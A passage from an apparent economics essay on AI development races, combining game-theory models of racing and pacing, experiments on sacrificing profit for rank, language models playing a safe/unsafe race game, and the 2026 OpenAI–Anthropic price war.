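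Dziuda and Bueno de Mesquita found that adding companies to the race raises the chance of catastrophe. A company's own haste does harm only if that company wins. With five companies, each wins a fifth of the time, so each has less reason to be careful. Having more rivals also gives a company less reason to rush, because a little more speed adds less to its chance of winning, but this effect is smaller.

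In the later paper, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that above a critical number of companies, even reaching AGI first has a negative expected value, but the companies still race. Suppose any company's AGI would have a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe. With the same stakes, getting there first is worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 300 = −20, while letting a rival get there first is worth −90. Winning is better by 70, and it would still be better by 70 if the loss from a catastrophe were 3,000, because the company faces the same risk of that loss whoever wins. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that the loss from a catastrophe also cancels out when players decide when to deploy AGI, so its size does not deter them.

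The risk cancels out completely only if the company's own AGI is as safe as its rival's. But a company can still prefer winning with a considerably more dangerous AGI to losing. If the rival's AGI carries a 30% risk, the company would rather win than lose as long as its own AGI's risk is below 47.5%.

None of this requires players to care about beating rivals for its own sake, although caring about it makes matters worse. In Dziuda and Bueno de Mesquita's model, only countries have an added wish to stop a rival from winning. If a company in the example had the same wish, and counted a rival's safe success as a loss of 50, it would accept a risk of up to 56% to win.

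### Slowing down first

According to UChicago Harris, the same research also found that a company that credibly commits to going more slowly can lead its competitors to slow down too. In the simplified race with two companies, each chooses a speed of 0.11. If A slowed to 0.08 while B kept its speed, A's expected payoff would fall from 11 to 9. But once B is sure that A will stay slow, B does better by slowing to about 0.10, because it is now more likely to win and so has more reason to worry about the danger from its own AGI.

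| | A expects | B expects | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither commits | 11 | 11 | 11% |
| A commits to 0.08 and B responds | 15 | 23 | 9% |

In the two-company market, a company could gain from having an aggressive manager, but here A gains by being cautious, because B responds with caution of its own. This works only if B believes A's commitment. Once B has slowed down, A would do better to speed up again, so an announcement that A can quietly abandon may not change B's behaviour.

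The commitment also gives A a gain of about 4 and B a gain of about 12, so under Grieco's formula A would refuse to go first if its k were above about 0.5. Profit-seeking is enough to start this race, but a fairly mild concern for rank could prevent one company from easing it.

### One reckless company

Models differ on whether more rivals make a race more dangerous. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) found that two competitors are usually the worst case, but Polborn and two other researchers found elsewhere that risk rises with the number of companies.

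The models differ in whose haste can cause a catastrophe. In Polborn's earlier model, every player has a working product, and the most reckless player determines the danger. A player that loosens its restrictions beyond everyone else's therefore raises the risk to itself whether or not it wins. More rivals don't reduce that added risk, but they make a small advantage less likely to decide the contest.

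In Polborn's numerical example, the gain from winning is a tenth of the loss from a catastrophe, and the chance of catastrophe depends on how strongly the contest favours the most powerful product.

| Players | Strength matters moderately | Strength is close to decisive |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7% | 42% |
| 5 | 4% | 32% |
| 10 | 3% | 21% |

Snidal also found that having more players helps, but for a different reason. With more players, each worries less about any one partner's gains. Polborn's players care about one another's gains only as far as those gains affect their own chance of winning.

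Polborn's other main result is that a desire to outrank rivals matters even if only one company has it. All players end up with the same restrictions, and the player that most values winning determines how strict these are. The others gain nothing by being more careful, because their care doesn't reduce the danger from the most reckless player. If one of the two players in the first column valued winning three times as much, the chance of catastrophe would rise from 7% to 16%, even though the other player valued winning no more than before.

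### When companies that want profit slow down together

Profit can also be a reason to wait. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two companies that can release an AI system now or test it first. Whoever releases first gets a larger share of the market, which can make both release too early. But the rival also learns from a release whether similar technology is safe, so each company may hold back and let the other take the risk. As the chance that the technology is unsafe rises, the companies go from releasing too early to maximize their joint profit to releasing too late. When the chance is high enough, neither releases early, which is also best for them jointly.

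In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked when two profit-seeking companies can achieve pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. At every moment, each company chooses a speed of development between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). A safety threshold, the level of capability that society can handle safely, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no risk while both companies are at or below the threshold. If either goes above it, a disaster can strike at any time and permanently end both companies' profits.

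A company with capability A whose rival has capability B earns a profit of exp(αA − βB), where exp is the exponential function. The company's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress reduces that profit at rate β. If α is 0.3 and β is 0.1, one more unit of capability raises the company's profit by 35%, while one more unit for its rival cuts it by about 10%. If both gain a unit, both earn 22% more.

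Suppose both companies are level with the threshold. If they pace, their capabilities grow at speed g and their profits at the rate g(α − β). If they race, their profits grow at the rate α − β, but they face a hazard, λ, which is the rate at which disaster strikes. Racing therefore adds (1 − g)(α − β) to the growth of profits and costs λ in risk. Both companies prefer pacing together when

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

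The hazard may rise as the companies move further above the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh therefore use an effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth as much as it is under the actual hazard.

With g at 0.5 and α at 0.3, the threshold for pacing is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 if β is 0.1, and 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 if β is 0.25. Surprisingly, pacing is possible at a lower hazard when rivals hurt each other more, because a higher β means that each company's progress cancels more of the other's and both gain less by racing.

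There is also an upper limit, (1 − g)α, above which always racing is no longer an equilibrium for the companies. This limit is 0.15 in both examples.

| What the companies can settle into | Effective hazard if β is 0.1 | Effective hazard if β is 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Racing only | Below 0.10 | Below 0.025 |
| Either racing or pacing | 0.10 to 0.15 | 0.025 to 0.15 |
| Pacing only | Above 0.15 | Above 0.15 |

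In the middle region, each company would still like to pull ahead alone. Take β = 0.1 and a constant hazard of 0.12, which means about an 11% chance of disaster in a year of racing if all the rates are annual. Suppose also that the companies discount future profits at a rate of 0.3, and that each picks one course and keeps to it forever. Their future profits, in multiples of current yearly profit and with A's first, are:

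| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 5.0, 5.0 | 2.7, 5.9 |
| **A races** | 5.9, 2.7 | 4.5, 4.5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If B kept pacing whatever A did, A could raise its payoff from 5.0 to 5.9 by racing, because its own profit would grow faster and B's progress would hurt it less. Pacing can last only because B can see A speed up and respond at once, which would reduce A's payoff to 4.5.

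The same companies can be stuck in a race that neither wants. If each expects the other to race regardless, each would get 2.7 from slowing down and 4.5 from racing. When leaders of AI companies call for a joint slowdown while continuing to race, their behaviour fits this middle region, even if they are sincere and don't enjoy winning.

### Hidden capabilities

B can respond only to progress it can see, and a company may work with a new model internally for some time before releasing it. Fudenberg and Koh therefore added a fixed lag between developing a capability and deploying it, during which the rival can't see it. A company that secretly starts racing can build a lead before its rival reacts. Because both then race at full speed, it keeps that lead until a disaster strikes.

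In the middle region, pacing lasts only if the lag is short enough. With the numbers used above, the lag can be at most about 2.4 years when the hazard is 0.12 and 1.1 years when it is 0.11. At the lower limit of 0.10, any lag makes pacing fail. Above 0.15, the lag doesn't matter, because racing alone isn't worth the risk even if nobody notices.

The companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model don't care about rank, but adding a negative weight on the rival's profit makes them care. While the companies are level, this weight reduces the value of joint pacing and joint racing in the same proportion, so they still prefer pacing at any hazard above 0.10. But a secret lead becomes more attractive because it also lowers the rival's profit. At a hazard of 0.12, the longest lag that still allows pacing shrinks quickly as the weight becomes more negative.

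| k in Grieco's formula | Rival weight | Longest lag that allows pacing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 29 months |
| 0.5 | −0.33 | 9 months |
| 1 | −0.5 | 5 months |
| 2.5 | −0.71 | 2 months |

Companies that want to be ahead for its own sake can still keep to a joint slowdown if they can watch each other closely, but they need much faster warning of a breach than companies that want only profit. The exact number of months depends on invented rates, but they would need faster warning at other rates too.

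Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could gain by committing to reveal internal progress, for instance by letting an outside evaluator such as METR work inside them. METR's assessment of Anthropic shows this is possible, but rivals may have learned too little from it because of the redactions.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, more information often made the race more dangerous. Teams in that model choose a level of safety only once, so a team that learns its rival is close can only respond by cutting corners in advance. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can change speed at any time, and information lets each one slow down without the risk that its rival will secretly pull ahead.

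### Fear of a rival that will never stop

Even two companies that want only profit may race if each suspects the other of wanting to win at any cost. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies this in a model where a company that stops developing can't start again and the danger comes from advancing the technology rather than using it.

They first assumed that both companies are known to be rational and can see each other stop. In one of their examples, a company's profit depends on its own technology and its share of the market. If the companies split the market evenly regardless of who is ahead, they stop at a technology level of 1.0. If a lead of one level wins 73% of the market, they can go on to 3.5, by which point the hazard is more than two and a half times as high. The concern for rank here is induced by customers, who reward whichever company is ahead.

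They then supposed that a company's rival might never stop, as a company with an extreme desire for rank would not. Stopping first is then a gamble, because such a rival would keep advancing and the risk would continue. In their example, the technology is very dangerous, and news that a company has stopped takes two units of time to arrive on average. If each company puts the chance that the other is rational below about 9%, both race until disaster strikes. Between 9% and 17%, they may either stop at once or race forever. Above 17%, two rational companies become less likely to race forever as that chance rises.

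When trust is at an intermediate level, faster news about a rival doesn't always help get companies to stop. A company that will soon learn whether its rival has stopped may wait for confirmation before stopping itself. If both do this, neither stops. Stopping first and counting on the other to follow becomes worthwhile only when news travels even faster.

A reputation for loving to win can therefore cause a race even if nobody actually loves to win. The reputation helps a company only if its rival backs off in response. When the rival's best response is to keep racing, the reputation makes disaster more likely for both.

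### The assumptions behind the results

The modellers had to assume what a disaster would cost a company. Fudenberg and Koh count only lost profits, and note that pacing would be easier if companies also considered the harm to others. Choi and colleagues assume that a company pays for only part of the harm it causes. A nearly bankrupt company has little future profit to lose, so the threat of disaster would restrain it less than it restrains the companies in either of Fudenberg and Koh's models.

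The case for pacing also depends on how safety improves. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the threshold rises at the same speed whatever the companies do. But safety researchers may need access to the most capable models, so slower development could slow their work too. If g fell from 0.5 to 0.2, the hazard needed for pacing would rise from 0.10 to 0.16 in the example with β at 0.1. On the other hand, companies in a hurry may take staff and computing power away from safety, as they do in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model. Racing would then be more dangerous than a fixed g implies, which would make pacing more attractive.

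The companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model also agree about the hazard, but real companies may not. Suppose A puts it at 0.05 and B puts it at 0.12. A estimates that racing together is worth 6.7 times its current yearly profit and that pacing is worth 5.0 times, so A will not agree to slow down. B estimates that A's refusal costs both companies money. B could easily conclude that A cares more about winning than about profit, when A only thinks the technology is safer than B does.

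## Experiments in which people give up gains to stay ahead

Outsiders seldom know what a company expected to earn from a deal it refused, but experimenters can tell people exactly what each choice will pay. If someone still accepts less money to make a rival lose even more, hope of later profit is less likely to be the reason.

### Managers who can see a rival's profits

Armstrong and Collopy (1996), in *Competitor Orientation*, ran a similar test on business decisions. (This Armstrong is a marketing professor, not the Armstrong of the race model.) Most of their 1,016 subjects were MBA students in the United States, and almost all had worked full-time. Each imagined being the marketing manager of a company called Big Guys and chose between a high price for a new product, which would earn the company $80 million over five years, and a low price, which would earn it $40 million.

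Some subjects saw only those two figures, while others also saw what a competitor would earn. In the "harm" version, the low price caused the competitor a heavy loss. In the "beat" version, charging the low price was the only way to earn more than the competitor.

| Version | Low price: own profit, rival's profit ($ million) | High price: own profit, rival's profit ($ million) | Chose the low price |
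|---|---|---|---|
| No competitor shown | 40 | 80 | 14% of 65 |
| Harm | 40, −100 | 80, 40 | 34% of 139 |
| Beat | 40, 20 | 80, 160 | 60% of 60 |

Six economics and finance professors looked at both versions with a competitor, and all agreed that the high price maximized profit.

In both versions, a subject who chose the low price gave up $40 million to cost the competitor $140 million. Under Grieco's formula, that is worthwhile if k is above 0.4, which corresponds to a rival weight of about −0.29. Someone who cared about the gap only when behind would never choose the low price in the harm version, because Big Guys finishes ahead at either price. In the beat version, the same person would choose it if k were above 0.5. Since 34% of subjects chose the low price in the harm version, some people seem to want to widen a lead they already have. The share was higher in the beat version, which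 suggests that others care about the gap only when they are behind.

The evidence for the second conclusion is weak. When Armstrong and Collopy told new groups of 40 that the profits covered 20 years, 45% chose the low price in the harm version and only 30% in the beat version. The researchers could not explain the drop, which may be due to chance because the groups were so small.

The 20-year version was meant to address the objection that subjects hoped to drive the competitor out and raise prices later, which would be an induced concern for rank. Armstrong and Collopy also had subjects judge past results, by choosing which of two managers to promote. The managers had run similar businesses in separate regions, one with a high price and one with a low price. In the strictest version, the two businesses also ended up with the same market value, so buyers of the businesses evidently saw no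 future benefit from the low price. Even so, 43% of 167 subjects favoured the manager who had earned less.

But choosing whom to promote is different from setting a price. Subjects might have used the rival's results to judge how hard each region was, and concluded that a manager who made $40 million where the rival lost $100 million had done well. The subjects' explanations are more consistent with a wish to win. One who chose the low price wrote, "I would definitely pay to harm my competitors." Of the 133 who chose that price and explained why, two thirds wrote about beating competitors and 38% discussed profits.

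The money in these experiments was imaginary. A student lost nothing by giving up $40 million, so the percentages may overstate how many would give up real money.

### When the points are worth money

Armstrong and Collopy also reviewed older experiments with simpler games, some of which paid players according to their scores. In one from 1959, Alvin Scodel and colleagues had 22 pairs play the same game repeatedly. If both players cooperated, each got 3 points. If only one defected, the defector still got 3 and the other got 1. If both defected, neither got anything, so defecting never earned a player more than cooperating would have. Yet in 20 of the 22 pairs, mutual defection was more common than mutual cooperation. Some players may have defected to punish a partner, but that can't explain why anyone defected first.

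In 1967, David Messick and Warren Thorngate paid subjects for each point they earned in a two-player game and told them to earn as much as possible. Players got 8 points each if both cooperated and 5 each if both defected. If only one defected, that player got 2 points and the other got 1. When players saw only their own earnings, about a third of them defected. When they also saw the other player's earnings, they defected in almost 90% of their last 20 choices.

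That figure probably exaggerates how many players wanted to be ahead. In this assurance game, a player who expects the other to defect earns 5 by defecting and only 1 by cooperating. A few players who wanted to win, or a suspicion that the partner did, could have pushed most pairs into mutual defection, and even players who wanted only money would then have kept defecting. Only a player with a k above 6 would defect just to get ahead of a partner who was certain to cooperate.

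Later studies mostly had similar results. Armstrong and Green (2006), in *Competitor-oriented Objectives*, describe how Dennis Arnett and Shelby Hunt extended the pricing experiment. They asked 365 MBA students with at least three years' business experience to imagine owning the company and choose one of four prices. Of these students, 56% sacrificed profit to harm the competitor.

David Griffith and Roland Rust had MBA students set prices in a game with three sellers and tied part of their pay to profit. Each seller could make $20 if all three charged $1.50. Students playing one another made an average of $7.19. Their prices were close to $1.36, the price that would put a seller furthest ahead of the others. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the students were trying to stay ahead, because sellers who undercut one another just to win customers also end up with low prices and low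 profits.

### Mistaking rank for profit

People may also chase rank because they think that is what a business is supposed to do. Armstrong and Green report a study by Mark Keil and colleagues in which 54 employees of multinational companies set prices in a simulated market. Those told to maximize profit earned more than those told to do the best they could, who priced aggressively to gain market share. If a one-line instruction can change behaviour this much, the aggressive pricing probably came more from habit than from a strong taste for rank.

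Many people also believe that market share leads to profit. When Armstrong and Collopy asked 102 marketing teachers and students what would happen to a company whose main goal was a higher market share, 57% expected higher long-term profits and 27% expected lower ones. A manager who believes this may give up profit for share while trying to maximize profit. An observer couldn't distinguish this mistake from a desire to outrank competitors, but evidence that the strategy loses money could correct the mistake.

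Armstrong and Collopy changed this belief by giving some subjects an article on the experience curve, the idea that a company's unit costs fall as it produces more over time. The article advised companies to cut prices so that their output would grow faster than their rivals', and their costs would fall faster too. Of those who read it, 59% chose the less profitable price, compared with 45% of those who did not. A neutral description of the same idea had no effect in one test and a small effect in another. The argument that a company must grow first and profit later is common in technology, and an AI company's managers have probably heard it many times.

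### Companies that aimed for market share

Armstrong and Collopy tested whether such goals cost real companies money, using interviews that the economist Robert Lanzillotti and colleagues had conducted at 20 large American companies in the late 1940s and the 1950s. They placed each company on a scale from profit alone to market share alone, based on the pricing goals its officials had described. They then compared the companies' returns on assets over five nine-year periods. The averages below come from their figures for the companies at the two ends of the scale.

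| Only stated goal | 1938–46 | 1947–55 | 1956–64 | 1965–73 | 1974–82 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit (4 companies) | 8.9% | 10.9% | 9.6% | 6.3% | 6.7% |
| Market share (6 companies, 5 in the last period) | 5.6% | 7.8% | 6.2% | 5.0% | 2.5% |

Across all 20 companies, a market-share goal correlated negatively with returns in every period, with correlations between −0.37 and −0.54. By 1994, all four profit-seeking companies had survived, while four of the six that sought only market share had failed. One of the failures was Gulf, an oil company that Chevron bought, though a takeover can be good for shareholders.

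The companies were in different industries, which could explain much of the gap. The four that sought profit included DuPont, General Electric and Alcoa, while the six that sought market share included a meatpacker, a grocery chain and a steelmaker. Selling groceries may simply have been less profitable than making chemicals, regardless of the managers' goals. The correlation was strongest in 1938–46, before the interviews began. Armstrong and Collopy took this as evidence that poor performance in the 1950s had not led companies to adopt market-share goals, but a lasting difference between industries would explain it equally well.

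Armstrong and Green, reviewing work that one of them had helped start, found further support but also one contrary result. Rodney Shrader studied 176 entries into foreign markets by 70 young high-technology companies and found lower profits where the company's prospectus had stated an ambition to lead the industry. Shrader's study is closer to the AI business, but it measured profit over only three years, which may be too short for an investment in market share to pay off. John Dawes found that companies more attentive to competitors reported better performance, though his measure of attentiveness also counted ordinary watchfulness, such as responding quickly to a rival's actions.

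### Rivals near the top

*Ranks and Rivals* (2006), by Stephen Garcia, Avishalom Tor and Richard Gonzalez, compared close rivals at different points in a ranking to test whether people care more about some ranks than others, which the studies above did not examine. According to the abstract in Gonzalez (2011), *Ranks, rivals and competition*, people were less willing to maximize joint gains when they and their rival ranked second and third than when they ranked 202nd and 203rd. They also became more competitive near the bottom of a ranking and near an important cut-off in the middle.

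The Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School's *Eyeing the Competition* describes one of the choices. Participants could take a 5% increase in earnings for both themselves and their rival, or 10% for themselves and 25% for the rival. Those near the top tended to take the first option, giving up half of their own possible gain. Preferring that option requires a k above one third in Grieco's formula.

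However, a high rank can be worth money. Only the 500 largest American companies appear on the Fortune 500 list, so a company near the cutoff might gain publicity by staying ahead. The same pattern appeared when participants made decisions for non-profit organizations, but non-profits also compete for donors, who may look at rankings.

In hypothetical scenarios, Burleigh and Meegan (2017) asked people whether they would share lecture notes with a classmate. When teachers graded students against one another, participants said they were less willing to help a classmate whose standing was close to their own. This grading rule creates a concern for rank because a classmate's improvement can lower one's own grade. If Garcia and colleagues' participants assumed that a higher rank brought similar benefits, they too may have been protecting later gains.

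Members of the public can also judge a deal by how the other side does. In *The Impact of In-group Favoritism on Trade Preferences* (2017), Diana Mutz and Eunji Kim asked a broad sample of Americans about trade policies that differed in which country gained or lost. Respondents valued gains to Americans more than gains to foreigners. Some, especially those who saw countries as competitors, preferred a policy that helped the United States and hurt its trading partner to one that helped both. This shows that they wanted the partner to lose, but not how much American income they would give up to make that happen. Survey respondents also don't negotiate trade agreements, although the governments that do may worry about what voters think.

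### A race with a prize for the leader

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, turned a simple AI race into an online game. They paired participants at random, and each played a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward one and a half. After the fifth round, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last.

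Unsafe also paid more in each round. Each player earned 1 unit if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If their choices differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. At the end, the player in front won a prize of 100 units, worth £2, which the players split if they tied. But a player who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

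If both players stick to one choice throughout, their average earnings are:

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions: that people would choose Unsafe less often at 90% than at 60%, and that their willingness to take risks, measured in a separate gambling task, would influence how often they chose it. The data supported neither prediction. In the main sample of 338, players chose Unsafe in about 56% of rounds at both levels. At 10%, a level the researchers added later, players chose it in 64% of rounds.

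The more interesting results came from analyses the researchers had not planned. The strongest predictor in the main analysis was the opponent's last move. For a player in an average position who had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were nearly twice as high when the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. In the type of regression the researchers had planned, this effect was smaller and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057).

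The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both had played Safe, players who were further ahead were less likely to choose Unsafe. This result was significant in one of the two full models (p = 0.048) but not in the other (p = 0.113), and the models differed only in whether they controlled for a player's first move. After a round in which a player had chosen Unsafe, the estimates were in the opposite direction. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that moves in one round depend on everything before it, so none of these estimates shows cause and effect.

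Even a clear effect of position would not have shown that players valued rank for its own sake, because the prize went to the leader, and a player who wanted only money also had good reason to stay in front. For example, if a race lasts nine rounds and the rival always plays Safe, a player who also always plays Safe earns 59. Playing Unsafe once and Safe afterwards wins by half a step and earns about 99 on average, even at a maximum risk of 90%.

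In this game, a player who wants to earn the most money sometimes has to lose. Suppose the risk is 90% and the rival always plays Unsafe. A player who also always plays Unsafe ties for first and expects to earn about 7. A player who plays Safe in the first round and Unsafe afterwards finishes half a step behind, but faces no setback and earns about 17 over nine rounds. A cleaner test of whether people value rank itself would remove the prize, still announce a winner, and see whether people continue to give up money to finish first.

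### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play the game, each against copies of itself. They compared the models with people, using data from Fernández Domingos and Han, who were among the researchers.

| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
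| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three small Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average, but it played differently from people in other ways. The opponent's last move was the best predictor of a person's next move but barely helped predict GPT-5.4-nano's. People also varied far more than any of the models. When Pham and colleagues sorted the games into 11 common patterns of play, the human players showed all 11, while all of Claude Opus 5's games fell into two.

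Claude Opus 5 almost always played Unsafe at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. It played Unsafe 33% of the time on average, which suggests that it mostly played Safe at 60% risk too. Two copies trying to maximize their combined earnings would make the same choices, since each earns 59 if both play Safe, while both playing Unsafe earns each of them 61 at 10% risk but only 27 at 60%. Either copy could have earned more at the other's expense with a single Unsafe move. This looks more like cooperation than a wish to win, although other reasoning could have led to the same choices.

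Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five companies, using only the two small OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. Adding companies had no consistent effect. It also changed the payoffs in each round, so these races aren't a clean test of the theory that more rivals make a race more dangerous.

In these larger races, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe more often when it was last (33%) than when it was leading (20%). But when the prompt described the company's executive as a keen risk-taker, it chose Unsafe more often when leading (63%) than when last (50%). One likely reason is that choosing Unsafe moves a player into the lead, so the leaders tend to be those that were already choosing it. This also makes the human results on position harder to interpret.

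The prompt's description of the executive affected the models' choices far more than position did. Changing the description from very cautious to very fond of risk raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A model's behaviour in this game therefore does not reliably predict what it would do under different instructions. By contrast, people's own attitudes to risk, as measured by the gambling task, hardly predicted how they played.

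The models may not always have understood the game either. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension only in Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model that was not one of the seven. It correctly recalled the rules 97% of the time but calculated expected earnings correctly only 17% of the time. Claude Opus 5 would presumably do much better, but without a similar test, we can't assume that each model's choices reflected what it was trying to achieve.

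### From students to chief executives

Business experience does not seem to remove the urge to beat a rival. Kim Corfman and Donald Lehmann found no substantial difference between executives and students in an experiment on advertising budgets. In Armstrong and Collopy's pricing experiments, 38% of the students with the least management education chose the less profitable option, compared with 55% of those with the most. The researchers had not assigned students to courses at random, so competitive people may have chosen the courses rather than become competitive by taking them.

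A chief executive has real profit at stake, advisers who can work out what a price cut will cost, and a board that can object. These differences from a ten-minute exercise could matter more than experience, and they should make it harder to give up large sums just to finish first. But the people who found and run AI companies may be unusually competitive, and we can't learn much about that by studying MBA students or online participants.

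The effect of seeing a rival's results seems more likely to apply to AI companies than any particular percentage from these experiments. In the pricing experiment, people who saw a competitor's profits were at least twice as likely to choose the less profitable option. Their leaders see competitors' scores constantly, and they compete near the top of the ranking, where Garcia and colleagues found people least willing to accept a rival's larger gain. Those scores can also affect sales and hiring, so a chief executive who watches them closely may still be thinking about profit.

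If the taste for rank is as common among chief executives as the harm version suggests it is among students, most chief executives don't have it. But one who does may be enough to affect the whole industry, because in Polborn's race model the player that most values winning sets the level of danger for everyone. If a third of chief executives had the taste and the three leading developers had chosen theirs at random, the chance that at least one of the three had it would be about 70%.

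## Prices, spending and hiring at AI companies, 2025–2026

The leaders of AI companies face choices like the ones in Armstrong and Collopy's pricing experiment, except that they don't know what each price will earn. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic fought a price war and promised hundreds of billions of dollars for computing power. Since 2025 several developers have also bid against one another for a small number of researchers. A company that wanted to outrank its rivals might do all of this, but so might one that wanted only profit. The prices a company cut and the customers or recruits it was willing to lose reveal more about its motives.

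### The price war of 2026

By March 2026, Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in spending by companies buying AI tools for the first time. Axios' *The AI spending flip* (2026) reports, using customer data from the payments company Ramp, that Anthropic received over 73% of this spending in March, whereas OpenAI had led 60 to 40 in early December 2025. Bonggolto's *OpenAI could cut ChatGPT prices to win you over from Claude* (2026) describes a Wall Street Journal report that by June OpenAI was considering steep price cuts and wanted to make them before Anthropic did.

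Developers charge business customers by the token, a short piece of text. They usually set one price per million tokens for text that goes into the model and a higher price for text that comes out. The main changes in this table come from Woolf (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI (input, output) | Anthropic (input, output) |
|---|---|---|
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 Sol at $5, $30; the smaller Luna at $1, $6 | |
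| 30 June | | Sonnet 5 at $2, $10, as a temporary offer |
| 24 July | | Opus 5 at $5, $25 |
| 30 July | Luna cut to $0.20, $1.20 | |
| 10 August | | Sonnet 5 offer made permanent |
| 21 August | Sol cut to $4, $20 for three months | |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Sol at $2, $10; GPT-6 Luna at $0.10, $0.50 | Opus 5.5 at $4, $20 |

Both companies also cut their prices for rereading earlier parts of a conversation, which makes up most of the bill when a model writes code over many steps.

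Some customers changed suppliers quickly. In May several hundred engineers at Rippling, which sells human-resources software, used Anthropic's models for 57% of their coding work and OpenAI's for 16%, according to The Information's *Anthropic’s Margin is OpenAI’s Opportunity*. By October OpenAI's share had risen to 52% and Anthropic's had fallen to 18%, the Chinese news service 新浪财经 reported in *OpenAI降价抢单成效显著* (2026). 凤凰网's *AI价格战升温* (2026), which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report, gives broader figures from OpenRouter, a start-up that gives developers access to many companies' models. Among about 120,000 businesses that used both OpenAI's and Anthropic's tools, Anthropic's share of spending fell from three quarters early in the year to about half in September.

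OpenRouter's customers are mostly start-ups and technology companies, though, and the two developers' total revenues show a different pattern. Dina (2026) reports OpenAI's revenue for the second and third quarters in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, and Nolan (2026) reports Anthropic's in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

| | Second quarter | Third quarter | Increase | Growth | Share of the two companies' total |
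|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion | $5.4 billion | 47% | 63% in both quarters |
| OpenAI | $6.7 billion | $10.0 billion | $3.3 billion | 49% | 37% in both quarters |

OpenAI's revenue grew by a slightly higher percentage, but Anthropic added more revenue, so a company that cared about rank could see the quarter as a win or a loss depending on which measure it used. Anthropic also counts all the sales that cloud companies make on its behalf, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales. This difference makes Anthropic look larger, but it shouldn't affect the growth rates much.

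### Why cut prices?

A price cut that looks aggressive can be only a response to lower costs. Nolan (2026) reports in *What AI slowdown?* that both companies said in September they were passing on savings from running their models more efficiently. If serving a customer becomes 20 cents cheaper, a company can cut its price by 20 cents and still earn as much from that customer as before.

OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80%, which is probably too much for efficiency alone to explain. Woolf sees the two companies' cuts as responses to each other, but also points to pressure from cheap models that anyone can download. In OpenAI's own comparison of quality and cost, Luna at its old price would have done worse than a DeepSeek model. Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) similarly describes customers in Silicon Valley and Europe moving to Chinese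 models as their AI bills rose.

An example with invented numbers shows how such a cut could be profitable. Suppose OpenAI charged ten customers $1 each for something that cost it 10 cents to supply, and nine of them were about to leave for a cheaper model. Keeping the price at $1 would earn OpenAI a profit of 90 cents from the one who stayed, while cutting it to 20 cents would keep all ten and earn $1. OpenAI would therefore have a reason to make the cut even if it didn't care how well Anthropic did.

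OpenAI undercut Anthropic in the middle of the range, where GPT-6 Sol cost half as much as Opus 5.5. But in September it priced GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model, at $10 and $50, the same as Anthropic's Fable 5.1. The companies' best models still had identical list prices in late November, according to a comparison by Parekh (*AI*, 2026). If OpenAI had mainly wanted to humiliate Anthropic, it would have had good reason to undercut Anthropic's best model too.

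One of OpenAI's discounts seems more hostile. The training company DataCamp, a large buyer of Anthropic's models, told The Information that OpenAI had offered it 40% off. According to 新浪财经, the offer required DataCamp to use OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, rather than competing tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenCode. The exclusion of OpenCode is easier to explain by future profit than by a wish to take business from Anthropic even at a loss, though OpenAI may have had both motives. OpenCode isn't an Anthropic product, and it lets programmers switch between companies' models with a single setting, so a customer who doesn't use it is less likely to leave OpenAI later.

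OpenAI probably did not expect to drive Anthropic out of business and then raise prices. Nolan reports that Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. Even if Anthropic had failed, DeepSeek and Google could still have undercut OpenAI. Customers who had switched to OpenAI could also easily switch back, and the head of one start-up that was making the move said his preference might change again.

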